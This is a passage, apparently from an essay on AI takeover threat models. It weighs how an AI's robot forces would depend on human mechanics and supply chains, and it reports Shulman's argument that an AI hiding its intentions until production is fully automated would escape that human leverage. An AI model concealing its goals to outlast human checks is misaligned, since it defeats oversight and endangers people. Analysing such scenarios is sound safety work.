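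robots left. Even with no fighting, their number would fall to 2 million in about 40 days. The mechanics could undo the AI's advantage by going home, although they never appeared in any of the ratios.

Shulman accepts that human supply chains would limit an AI that revealed its intentions early. But if it hid them until people had built fully automated supply chains, robots would have replaced mechanics and power-station workers as well as soldiers, and a workers' strike would no longer hurt the AI.
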